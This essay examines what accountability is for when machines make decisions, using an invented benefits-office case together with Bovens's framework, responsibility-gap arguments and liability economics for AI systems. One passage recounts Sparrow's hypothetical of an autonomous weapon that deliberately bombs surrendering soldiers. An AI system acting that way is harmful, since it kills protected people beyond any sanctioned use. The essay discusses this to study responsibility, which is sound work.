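# What accountability is for, and whether its purposes still require a responsible human when a machine decides

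## What accountability is and what it is said to be for

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A well-known slide that circulates online as part of a 1979 IBM presentation reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

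Nobody has authenticated the slide. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it said that it came from internal training in 1979, and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archives searched several times and found nothing, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Readers in *IBM*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, deciphered other text showing through the paper. That text, headed "The computer mandate", gives a computer whatever authority its social environment grants, the responsibility to perform as the programmer directed, and no accountability. A hoaxer is unlikely to have added this text, so the slide is probably a real handout, but its date and occasion rest on one person's word. An article on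 IBM's website, Doug Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, credits the line to a 1979 training manual, but this is weak confirmation because the company's archives found nothing.

Whether or not the slide is genuine, its argument is missing a step. The conclusion follows only if management decisions must be made by someone who can be held accountable, and whether they must depends on what accountability is for. If its purpose is to make decision-makers careful, a machine that errs less often than an official who fears punishment might serve that purpose without any threat. Threatening the people who chose the machine might serve it too. If the purpose is to establish who was at fault after a disaster, the machine's reliability is irrelevant. A person who has lost money through a decision may want somebody to give reasons for it, even somebody who was not at fault. An organisation trying to learn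 from a failure needs an accurate record of what happened, and may not need to blame anyone to get one.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, the writer Andy Masley takes the slide to mean only that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees with this, but replies that social punishment is just a means to a goal. One contributor to the Metabunk thread raised a different objection, that whoever delegated authority to the computer is certainly accountable.

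### A benefits office

An invented case will make the purposes easier to compare. A public agency pays housing support. Claimants send in forms and bank statements, and software compares them with past cases and marks each claim "pay" or "refuse". An official then opens the file and confirms or changes the mark. The agency expects each official to finish eighty files a day, which allows about six minutes a file. One claimant has irregular wages. The software wrongly classifies them as a second income and marks her claim "refuse", the official confirms the mark, and she loses her flat.

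The official is the reviewer, the person who checks or approves a machine's output case by case. The agency is the deployer because it put the system to use, and the company that built the software is the developer. The refusal counts as an automated decision because the machine determined its content, even though a person approved it.

### Bovens's definition

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability narrowly enough to test cases against the definition. Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits without agreeing on what was missing. His definition requires an actor, who gives an account, and a forum, which receives it. The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an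 audit office. It need not have appointed the actor or delegated anything to them, and courts usually have not.

The actor must be obliged to explain and justify what he did. The obligation can be formal, as with a summons before a tribunal, or informal, as with a press conference, and an organisation can impose it on itself by commissioning an audit. Publishing information is not enough, so Bovens does not treat transparency as a synonym for accountability. The agency could publish its refusal rates every month without any forum examining them.

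The forum must then be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who often have no formal power to punish, can still secure redress, and because forums sometimes reward actors. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a minister's resignation or the ordeal of explaining oneself on television. A forum may also block or amend the decision, which is probably what the claimant cares about most. Accountability differs from merely providing information because consequences are possible, even if none follow in a given case.

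According to the political philosopher Theodore Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. On Bovens's definition, that looks more like another form of control. He treats accountability as one form of control among several, and he excludes orders, financial incentives and regulations in themselves because they do not work through an actor's explanation and justification. An engineer who retrains the benefits software controls it without any such explanation or justification from the software. The slide's premise therefore holds in Bovens's sense of the word, but it remains open whether control alone would serve the same purposes.

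"Accountable" is also used as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act transparently and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, in which a forum can call an actor to account. An agency can have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism, or the reverse. Here, "accountability" means the mechanism.

### Three standards for judging it

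An accountability arrangement can exist and still be a bad one. Bovens offers three standards for telling.

- By the democratic standard, an arrangement is good if elected bodies can monitor and evaluate what the executive does and get it to change course. In the example, parliament would need to learn how many entitled people the software turns away, and have the power to make the agency do something about it.
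- By the constitutional standard, the test is whether the arrangement curbs abuse of power. This takes a forum with real powers of investigation, and sanctions strong enough to have a preventive effect. A tribunal that can demand the case file and overturn the refusal would count for a good deal.
- By the learning standard, officials must get feedback and have reason to act on it. If the tribunal overturns two hundred refusals for the same misclassified wages and nobody tells the people who maintain the software, the arrangement fails, however fair each hearing was.

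The standards can conflict. Bovens notes that judicial review may satisfy the constitutional standard but violate the democratic one, because judges then limit what an elected legislature can do. Heavy anti-corruption controls can make an organisation so focused on procedure that it is less able to reflect on its own work.

None of Bovens's three direct standards requires the forum to identify the guilty person. They mostly concern how those in power will act in future. He discusses guilt elsewhere, when he asks which member of an organisation should answer, and when he mentions catharsis, the closure that public hearings can bring after a tragedy, as an indirect benefit.

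### The incentive role and the blame role

In its incentive role, accountability affects how people act before anything has gone wrong, because they expect consequences. This role includes deterrence, which means preventing harmful conduct through an expected penalty. The blame role consists of finding, after a failure, that someone was at fault, and the responses that follow. The two roles differ in when they operate, whom they are directed at and what would count as success, but they are easy to confuse because one disciplinary hearing can serve both.

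An incentive has to work before the refusal letter goes out. It can sensibly apply to anyone whose conduct affects the chance of error, including people who have done nothing wrong, and it succeeds if fewer entitled claimants lose their support. It might succeed completely without the agency ever disciplining anyone. Blame comes after the letter. It should fall only on people who were at fault, in proportion to their fault, and it succeeds if the finding is correct. Even if the agency closed the next day, leaving no future conduct to influence, the claimant could still want to know whose fault it was.

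Each role can occur without the other:

| | Finding of fault | No finding of fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives people a reason to take care** | Penalty for negligence: a court fines the agency for skipping checks that a reasonable agency would make | Strict liability: the developer pays for every wrongful refusal its software causes, however carefully it worked |
| **Gives people no reason to take care** | Scapegoat: the agency dismisses a reviewer who had no means of spotting the error | No-fault compensation: a tax-funded scheme pays the claimant without asking who caused her loss |

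Negligence is liability that applies only if the defendant took less care than was reasonable, so a penalty for it implies that the defendant was at fault. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. The idea is also familiar outside machines. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for the point that a person can be accountable, without being responsible, for harm done by a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact. The lower row slightly oversimplifies. Dismissing a scapegoat may well teach the remaining staff something, such as to keep their names off difficult files, but it does not teach them to check claims. And a compensation scheme funded by charges that rise with each agency's errors would belong in the upper row.

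In practice the roles depend on each other, because a threat stops deterring if nobody ever carries it out. Suppose a reviewer can expect reprimands for 8 of every 10,000 files if she skims them, and for 2 if she reads them properly. Her whole incentive to read carefully is the six reprimands she avoids. That difference falls to zero if the agency never reprimands anyone, or if it issues eight reprimands whatever she does. A fault-based threat therefore deters only if people are actually found at fault, and with tolerable accuracy.

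An agency is always tempted to let the findings lapse. Once the claimant has lost her flat, a hearing takes staff time, uses up goodwill and does not give her the flat back, so managers who weigh only that one case may prefer to drop it. Dropping one case changes little, but after many dropped cases the staff stop expecting to be held to account. Strict liability reduces the dependence on blame, because the developer has to pay whether or not anyone judges it careless.

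### The responsibility gap

Blame has conditions that a mere incentive does not, and some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which no human meets those conditions. Andreas Matthias named this situation the responsibility gap in 2004. *The responsibility gap* starts from the view that it is just to hold a person responsible only if she had suitable control over her conduct and its results. On this view, she must know the particular facts of the action and be able to freely decide and choose among alternatives in light of those facts.

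Ordinary machines satisfy these conditions through a handover. The manufacturer specifies how the device will behave, and whoever operates it within that specification takes over control and responsibility. Matthias gives the example of a candle owner who burns down his house. He is responsible if he was using the candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle exploded, because the implicit instructions for a candle don't cover explosions.

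Matthias argues that the handover fails with learning machines because their behaviour is not fixed when they leave the factory. He imagines an adaptive lift that makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The lift had adjusted its own parameters to the building's traffic, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this behaviour. Nor can anyone read what a neural network has stored, as they could with an older program written as explicit rules. A system that learns by trial and error in its working environment will also make errors by design. One obvious remedy is to have a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this for his example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because if there were an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machine. He thinks society cannot realistically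 give up such machines, and so must change its moral practice and its law.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concludes instead that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considers who could be tried for the crime. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and they cannot control or predict the choices of a system that learns from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does who fires long-range artillery, but if the weapon really selects its own targets, he would be answering for choices he did not make. Trying the machine makes no sense unless people can punish it, and Sparrow holds that punishment requires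 a capacity to suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them and too little for anyone to hold them responsible.

Sparrow's main argument does not carry over well to a benefits office. It concerns machines that act for reasons of their own, and software that sorts housing claims has no ends in his sense. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A smaller argument of his fits much better. He describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision to fire but relies on a computer's display of which objects are hostile, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the display was wrong. The reviewer with six minutes and a mark on her screen is in much the same position.

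A more important weakness here is that Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, saying that he will seldom need to distinguish them. He requires control and knowledge of the particular outcome, but strict liability requires neither. He also argues that statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, does not help assign responsibility because it cannot guarantee against errors. He may be right about blame for a single refusal. But a developer who knows that 3 in 100 refusals will be wrong knows enough to respond to the incentive of being charged for those three, and an agency that knows this and buys the software anyway has made a choice that someone could examine for fault. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly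 advertising the dangers. Any responsibility gap is in assigning blame, and it is widest for people who consider only the moment when the machine produced its output.

### Four people who might answer

Decisions pass through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the benefits office, at least four people could be asked to answer for the refusal, and each had a different degree of control and knowledge.

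The reviewer had the claimant's file open and could have changed the mark. She knew the facts of the claim, or could have found them with more time, but she had no say over the software or the quota. Her manager set the quota of eighty files. He never saw this claim, but he could see how often reviewers change a mark and how often tribunals overturn a refusal, and he could have given reviewers twenty minutes a file. The deployer's executive bought the system, decided which claims it would handle and could have switched it off. The developer's lead engineer chose the data and tested the error rates. She may have known that irregular wages cause errors, but she probably did not know that reviewers would have six minutes to notice them.

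When many people contribute to a decision, a forum has to choose among them or hold the organisation to account. Bovens distinguishes four strategies. Corporate accountability treats the agency or company as the actor, so the forum doesn't have to find a responsible individual. Under hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers for everybody, as a minister does before parliament. Collective accountability lets the forum pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small bodies such as cabinets. Individual accountability judges each official by their own contribution. Bovens considers it the most morally adequate strategy when sanctions are at stake, but it is also the hardest to apply when many people are involved.

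The choice among the four depends on what accountability is meant to achieve. To reduce wrongful refusals, it may be enough to charge the agency or the developer for each one, since their managers and engineers can then work out which change is cheapest. To establish fault, the forum has to find out what each person knew and could have done. That is slow work, and the reviewer is the easiest of the four to find because her name is already on the file. She may well have had the least control. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position.

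## The deterrence view: people take care because they will bear the consequences

The person who pays for precautions is often not the person they protect. A manager who allows reviewers six minutes a file saves on wages, but the claimant bears the loss if a reviewer misses a wrongful refusal in that time. If the manager considers only his own budget, he will allow too little time, even when ten more minutes would prevent far more harm than they cost. On the deterrence view, accountability exists to make people weigh such losses before they choose. It does this by moving the claimant's loss, or some equivalent, onto people whose choices affect the chance of error.

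The threat of a lawsuit can save society far more than victims ever recover in damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives an example in which an accident that does 100 in harm is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts its probability to 1%. A lawsuit would cost the victim 200, so no victim sues, no injurer takes care, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, injurers would take care, and the expected total cost would be 0.01 × (100 + 200) + 1, or 4. Each victim would lose money by suing, but society would be better off if injurers expected to be sued.

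The same reasoning counts against procedures that change nobody's conduct. Shavell calls a lawsuit that makes nobody more careful a pure waste. He cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. About half of American injury litigation concerns car accidents, and he suspects that much of it may achieve little, because drivers are careful mainly out of fear of injury or criminal charges. A strict believer in deterrence would also have to call a disciplinary hearing in the benefits office a waste if it changed nobody's conduct.

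### The Hand formula

The best-known rule for how much care to require comes from a dispute over whether a barge should have had a human attendant on board. The American judge Learned Hand (1947) stated it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew had readjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, which then broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody knew it was leaking.

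Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury it would cause if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B < PL. Hand held that it was fair, in a crowded wartime harbour, to require an attendant on board during working hours. He remarked that the barge must not become the attendant's prison, and left open whether one had to be on board at night.

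He also considered what the attendant could have changed. The tug's crew would have ignored any protest about the mooring lines, so the attendant's absence did not make the owner liable for the breakaway. But the attendant would have gone below, found the damage and called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking. The court held the absence against the owner only for the part of the accident that an attendant could have prevented, and it is sensible to treat the absence of a human reviewer in the same way.

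Shavell states the rule more generally. Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h. Spending on care should rise until the last unit spent prevents just one unit of expected harm, a level Shavell calls x*. If the only choice is whether to take a single precaution that lowers the probability from p to p′, it is worth taking when x < (p − p′)h. Hand's formula is the special case in which the precaution removes the whole risk. Supporters of the deterrence view accept that, under either rule, some accidents are not worth preventing.

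### Negligence and strict liability

Shavell first takes the simplest case, in which only the injurer can affect the risk and courts make no mistakes. Negligence and strict liability then produce the same level of care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays x for care and expects to pay p(x)h in damages. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so he chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts set the required level of care at x*, spending more gains him nothing, because x* already frees him from liability. If he spends less, he becomes liable, and his total of x + p(x)h is higher than x*. So he again chooses x*, and under these assumptions no court would ever find anyone negligent.

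Courts need much more information to apply negligence than to apply strict liability. Besides observing the harm, they must observe how much care the defendant took and work out how much would have been best. They cannot include a precaution in the standard of care if they cannot observe it, and Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. It may be just as hard for a court to observe how thoroughly a developer tested its software on claimants with irregular wages, but a strictly liable developer has a reason to do that testing anyway.

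The rules also lead people to undertake different amounts of a risky activity. Suppose the agency is considering whether to automate a further class of claims. After paying for every reasonable check, it would save 300 a claim, but automation would add 400 a claim in expected harm. Under negligence the agency goes ahead, because it has met the standard and the claimants bear the 400. Under strict liability the agency would have to pay the 400 itself, so it leaves the claims with officials. In Shavell's notation, the social aim is to maximise b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), where z is how often someone engages in the activity and b(z) is the benefit they get from it. A defendant who has met the negligence standard leaves out p(x)h, and so engages in the activity too often. The excess grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care.

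Strict liability can weaken victims' incentive to take care. A claimant who expects full compensation, for example, has less reason to send complete bank statements. Courts can restore that reason with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims. But victims who take due care still do not bear their losses, so they may expose themselves to the risk too often. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to take the right amount of care and to engage in their activities the right amount. He prefers strict liability where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. A benefits office looks like such a case, since people can hardly choose how often they need housing support.

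Claimants also cannot put pressure on the firm the way customers can. Buyers who can judge how dangerous a water heater is will pay less for a risky one, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve it even without liability. The claimant never bought the software and cannot take her claim to a competing agency. In Shavell's terms she is a stranger to the firm, and market prices do not reflect strangers' losses unless the firm is liable for them.

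### What an outcome reveals about effort

Shavell's basic model assumes the injurer is indifferent to risk, but most people would pay to avoid a small chance of ruin. Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the trade-off this creates for an employer who can see a worker's results but not her effort. Results depend on both effort and luck, so tying pay to them gives the worker a reason to try but also exposes her to risk. The employer then has to compensate her for that risk, or she won't take the job.

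Holmström's solution depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result if the worker worked hard, divided by its probability if she did not. Under the best contract, she receives a bonus when the ratio is above 1 and a penalty when it is below 1, and both grow as the evidence gets stronger. From this he derives the informativeness principle, that a further piece of information is worth using in a contract if and only if it adds something about what the worker did. He credits the principle to papers that he and Shavell each published in 1979.

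The reviewer could expect two reprimands per 10,000 files if she read them properly and eight if she skimmed, so the ratio for a reprimand is 2/8, or one quarter. A reprimand is therefore fair evidence that she skimmed. But suppose the software has misread a record that her screen never displays. She will miss the error equally often whether she reads or skims, so the ratio is 1, and penalising her for it makes her job riskier without making her more careful.

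The size of the harm can also be uninformative about how much care someone took. Holmström gives the example of burglary insurance, where the householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglars take. The householder should then pay a fixed amount towards any claim, and the insurer should cover the rest. By the same logic, a reviewer's penalty should not depend on whether the claimant lost her flat or spent a week worrying about it, unless the file showed beforehand how much was at stake.

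This seems to contradict Shavell's model, in which the injurer pays for all the harm. The results differ because some parties can bear risk better than others. Holmström notes that nothing is lost when a risk-neutral party bears the whole result. Shavell finds that when injurers are risk-averse and uninsured, the best level of damages under strict liability is lower than the harm. Unlike a reviewer, an agency or a large developer can spread its losses over many thousands of claims. The deterrence view therefore supports charging the organisation for the harm, while holding the individual responsible only for what the evidence shows about her work.

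Holmström thinks we need a broader reading of the familiar accounting principle that people should answer only for what they control. A reviewer does not control her colleagues' error rates, but they help to separate her effort from her luck. If every reviewer's errors doubled in the week of a software update, her own doubled rate is weak evidence about her effort. He warns, though, that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation between them.

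### The benefits office in numbers

Suppose a wrongful refusal does 100,000 of harm, and a proper check, including a call to the employer, costs 500 and catches 60% of errors. The value of a check then depends on how often the software is wrong.

| Software's error rate | Expected harm per unchecked file | Harm that a check prevents | Prevented harm minus cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,200 | +700 |
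| 0.83% | 833 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 300 | −200 |

The break-even rate is 500 ÷ (0.6 × 100,000), or about 0.83%. An agency that bears the full harm will pay for checks when the rate is higher than this and drop them when it is lower, and on this view it will be right to drop them. At a rate of 0.5%, for example, a rule requiring a human to check every file would cost 500 per file to prevent an average of 300 in harm.

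The arithmetic assumes that every file is equally likely to be wrong. If the overall error rate is 0.5% but all the errors fall on the tenth of claimants who have irregular wages, the rate among those claimants is 5%. Checking one of their files prevents 3,000 of harm on average, and checking anyone else's prevents none. The agency should then check only those claimants' files, provided it knows where the errors are. Finding out may require some checks that cost more than the harm they prevent in the files checked. A single check that exposes a software fault can also prevent the same error in hundreds of later files, a benefit the table leaves out.

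The 60% catch rate is another convenient assumption. The real rate depends on how attentive the reviewer is, and her attention may fade when only one file in two hundred contains an error. The table also leaves out wrongful payments and cases where a reviewer mistakenly overturns a correct refusal. The error rate is fixed in the table, although the developer can change it in practice.

### When the developer can improve the machine

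*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the error rate depends on the developer's choices. The model uses no data, but it shows how two parties' incentives can conflict.

An expert, such as a physician, chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. The safe treatment brings her no gain and does no harm. The risky one gains her V, but with probability q the case is a bad one. The risky treatment then does harm H, which is larger than V, to somebody else, and she loses d in reputation. She can buy advice from an AI system. With probability p the system's information is sound and its advice is correct. Otherwise it has hallucinated and its advice is no better than a coin toss, so overall the advice is right with probability (1 + p)/2. She can check the advice at a cost k, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability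 m. Everyone knows the technology's baseline accuracy, p₀. The developer can pay to raise accuracy above p₀, but the expert cannot see whether it has.

De Chiara and colleagues focus on high-risk choices, meaning those where the expert should stay with the safe option unless she gets good evidence. Under operator liability the expert pays for the harm, so her losses match society's and she uses the system as she should. She ignores it if its accuracy is low, checks favourable advice before acting on it if accuracy is moderate, and acts on it without checking if accuracy is high.

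Under developer liability, she can pass liability for the harm to the developer by following the advice, so she risks only her reputation. If she has little reputation to lose, she follows every favourable recommendation without checking it. If she has more to lose, she may check too rarely, or check and then act on advice so unreliable that she should have ignored it. She may also refuse a risk worth taking because she knows she won't check and fears for her reputation.

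Operator liability has looked better so far, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the system. Buyers cannot see the extra accuracy, so they will not pay more for it, and somebody else pays for the harm. Whatever accuracy buyers expect, the developer earns most by spending nothing, so sensible buyers come to expect p₀. A liable developer invests until another unit of accuracy costs as much as the damages it saves. Those damages are qH/2 if the expert does not check and (1 − m)qH/2 if she does, with the half appearing because a hallucinating system gives favourable advice half the time. Checking reduces the developer's investment because the expert catches some of the errors the developer would otherwise have paid for. For the same reason, the machine can become less accurate when people get better at spotting hallucinations, and De Chiara and colleagues show that this loss of accuracy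 can be inefficient.

Operator liability therefore encourages better checking, while developer liability encourages a better machine. Operator liability can be the better rule only if checking is worth the effort and baseline accuracy lies in the middle range where a fully liable expert would check. Outside that range she does not check even when she is liable, and the developer still has no reason to invest in a better machine. In the model, a developer that is liable for the harm prevents reckless use of a poor system by pricing it so high that the expert does not buy it.

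Near the top of the middle range, developer liability is already the better rule, even though a liable expert would still check. Solving De Chiara and colleagues' equations with their illustrative values (V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8, k = 0.2) shows that a fully liable expert would check when the unimproved system's advice is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Developer liability becomes the better rule at about 83%. These percentages are specific to the example, in which the accuracy gained by making the developer liable outweighs the checks lost well before checking stops being worthwhile.

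Better technology can also lead experts to stop checking too early. Under developer liability, an expert with a reputation to protect may check, but she weighs the cost only against her own loss and not the victim's, so she stops while society would still want her to continue. In the benefits office, suppose an error costs the reviewer 30,000 in lost prospects while the developer pays the claimant. At a 3% error rate, a check saves her 540, so she spends the 500 it costs. The remaining harm and the check together cost 1,700 a file. If the software improves to a 2% error rate, a check saves her only 360, so she stops, and the expected harm is 2,000 a file. In the full model, the developer foresees this and may have to spend more on accuracy, and total profits can fall as the baseline improves.

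One compromise is to make the operator liable unless she checked the machine's output, and the developer liable if she did. De Chiara and colleagues find that this conditional rule considerably narrows the case for plain operator liability. It also leads to more checking than is worthwhile, because checking protects the operator from damages. If a court can verify that she checked but not what she found, an expert with little reputation at stake may check, discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway. Once the technology is accurate enough that nobody checks, the developer is never liable and stops investing.

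Much of this depends on the developer's investment being hidden. If buyers could observe accuracy, operator liability alone would produce both the right checks and the right investment, because the developer could charge for every improvement. Reliable public testing of error rates would therefore weaken the case for suing developers. In the model, the expert herself is also the person who pays. In the benefits office, the operator is the agency, and even if it wants checks, it has to get them from an employee with eighty files on her desk.

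### Users who trust the machine too much

In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) start from a market where the price does respond to accuracy. They find that when users are well informed, full liability for the user is best, as in the case of visible accuracy just described, because the manufacturer earns back its investment through the price. They then suppose that the user has automation bias, which in their model means overestimating how often the machine is right.

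Their user makes an effort to find out how much benefit a risky decision would bring if the machine's favourable prediction is correct, as a doctor might ask whether a patient who does have cancer would benefit from intensive treatment. She does not check the prediction itself. If she learns that the risky decision would bring no benefit, she takes the safe course, and a wrong prediction then does no damage. A user who underestimates the chance of a wrong prediction sees less point in this effort and puts in too little, even when she is fully liable.

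In the benefits office, an agency that believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is really 2% expects a check to prevent 300 of harm. It therefore skips the check, which would actually prevent 1,200, even though it will pay in full for every wrongful refusal. The effect of damages depends on the agency's own estimate of the risk. With an estimate of 0.5%, damages would have to rise from 100,000 to more than about 167,000 per error before the agency would carry out the check.

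The bias also distorts the manufacturer's choice. If the accuracy users perceive rises faster than real accuracy, the manufacturer invests too much, because users overpay for each improvement; if it rises more slowly, the manufacturer invests too little. Moving some liability from the user to the manufacturer can help, though only under conditions that are hard to verify in practice. The direct effect is harmful, since a user who bears less liability makes even less effort, but an indirect effect can outweigh it. Where the manufacturer was investing too much, sharing the liability leads it to choose a somewhat less accurate system, and users respond with more effort. Obidzinski and Oytana add that the effect working through the user's effort tends to be strongest when the bias is large and the machine very reliable, because the user's mistake is then large relative to the true error rate.

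The two models agree on more than their headline results suggest. In both, users should bear the liability if they know how accurate the system is and pay accordingly. Hidden accuracy weakens that conclusion, and misplaced trust also weakens it in some conditions. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a monopolist has no reason to correct its customers' excessive trust, so the problem may persist. How often reviewers over-trust machines in practice, and whether accountability makes them do so less, are questions for experiments.

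### Defendants who cannot pay

A penalty deters only up to the amount the defendant has to lose, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an independent reviewer is liable for the full 100,000 of harm from an error but owns only 40,000. If the error rate is 2% and a check catches 60% of errors, checking lowers her expected payments by 0.02 × 0.6 × 40,000, or 480. The check costs 500, so she skips it, even though it would prevent an expected 1,200 of harm. Doubling the damages would not change her decision, because she already could not pay the original sum.

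Insolvency is a serious objection to any scheme that makes the reviewer the main target, and automation extends the objection to companies. A careless official makes errors one at a time, but faulty software repeats the same error in every similar file. Ten thousand wrongful refusals, each causing 100,000 in harm, come to a billion. A developer worth 50 million would pay a twentieth of that before going bankrupt, so most of the harm would not enter its calculations. De Chiara and colleagues assume that everyone can pay, as do Obidzinski and Oytana.

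Several remedies keep the incentive to take care by shifting liability to another party. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm that its employees do at work, which gives the party with more money a reason to supervise them. In a 2005 model that Obidzinski and Oytana discuss, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier found that consumers who can pay in full should bear all the liability for harm they do to others with a product. If they cannot, it may be best to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. In the benefits office example, the developer would pay whatever the agency could not. If nobody in the chain can cover the loss, liability has to be replaced with compulsory insurance or with rules that apply before harm occurs, such as compulsory testing.

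Shavell finds that liability can still encourage care when defendants are insured. An insurer that can observe how careful its customers are will charge careless ones more, which gives them a financial reason to take care. An insurer that cannot observe care will tend to sell only partial cover, so customers still bear some of the loss and have some reason to be careful. Neither arrangement helps much when the potential harm far exceeds the defendant's wealth, because someone who would not have to pay most of a loss has little reason to insure against it.

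### People who do not calculate

A reviewer on her seventieth file of the day may miss an error because she is tired, or because the software got the last two hundred files right and she has stopped looking closely. She is not calculating her expected damages. If carelessness is mostly a lapse that nobody chooses, it is not obvious how the threat of consequences could reduce it.

Shavell answers by separating the lapse from the habit behind it. A driver cannot prevent a sneeze that makes the car swerve, or a moment's inattention, but he can choose how attentively he drives in general, for example how often he looks in the mirror and how often he changes lanes. Courts mostly see the lapse, because the habit is hard to observe. Injurers who know this tend to take more care than is worthwhile, to reduce the risk of being found negligent for a momentary lapse. In the same way, a reviewer might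 make a routine of opening the bank statements before she looks at the software's mark. This reply works only if she can choose her routine, and a quota that allows six minutes a file may leave her no choice.

The manager, the agency's executive and the developer's engineers have more time to think than the reviewer, and presumably weigh the consequences before they choose. The deterrence view is therefore more plausible for them than for the reviewer, though the evidence may show otherwise. On this view, no human has to be involved at the moment of decision, as long as someone who shaped the system expects to bear the consequences of its errors.

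People who do respond to incentives may respond to the wrong thing. Holmström concludes from 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial rewards inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that it is sometimes best not to tie pay to performance. He cites the US bank Wells Fargo, where powerful but misaligned bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. A benefits agency could create a similar problem by penalising reviewers for every refusal that a tribunal overturns. Claimants rarely appeal when their claims are approved, so a reviewer in doubt would be safest approving the claim without reading it.

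## The blame view: people are owed a finding of fault

Supporters of the blame view think the agency may owe the claimant a disciplinary hearing even if it changes nobody's conduct, which would make it a waste on the deterrence view. Suppose the manager in the benefits office had read a memo warning that the software misclassifies irregular wages, and ignored it because a fix would have slowed his team down. He has since retired, and the agency has scrapped the software, so penalising him would prevent no further errors of that kind. But he put his productivity figures ahead of people's homes, and on the blame view the claimant has a right to have someone establish this and say so.

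A supporter of deterrence can reply that dropping the case would weaken the threat to other managers. That is a good reason to hold the hearing, but the same reasoning could support framing an innocent manager, if doing so frightened the others just as effectively and nobody ever found out. Framing him would still be wrong, simply because he didn't do it. The blame view requires the findings to be accurate, while deterrence requires only that people believe they are.

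The traditional explanation is desert. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, quotes Derk Pereboom's definition of its basic form, on which a person deserves blame just because she did the act, understanding its moral status, and not because blaming her would have good effects. Retributivism adds that wrongdoers ought to suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing. Someone can accept desert without accepting retributivism. The claimant may think the manager deserves her anger and a formal finding against him, and still see nothing good in his suffering.

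### Resentment and goodwill

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) starts from ordinary feelings instead of a theory of desert. Philosophers defending punishment and moral condemnation often pointed to how well they regulate behaviour. Strawson's imagined opponent replies that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for these practices, and Strawson agrees that the defence leaves something out.

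It leaves out how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson thinks we demand some degree of goodwill from everyone we deal with, including strangers in passing transactions, and resent its absence. The claimant loses her flat whether a conscientious reviewer missed the error or the manager ignored the memo, but only the manager's conduct gives her much to resent.

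Some pleas show that a particular injury doesn't warrant resentment. "She didn't know" and "they left her no alternative" are excuses of this kind, and the reviewer with six minutes a file could offer both. A claimant who accepts them still regards the reviewer as a responsible person who owes claimants some care. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", concern the person instead of the injury. They invite what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a subject for management, treatment or training. If you see a person entirely in this way, you can talk and even negotiate with him, but you can't resent him, forgive him, reason with him or quarrel with him.

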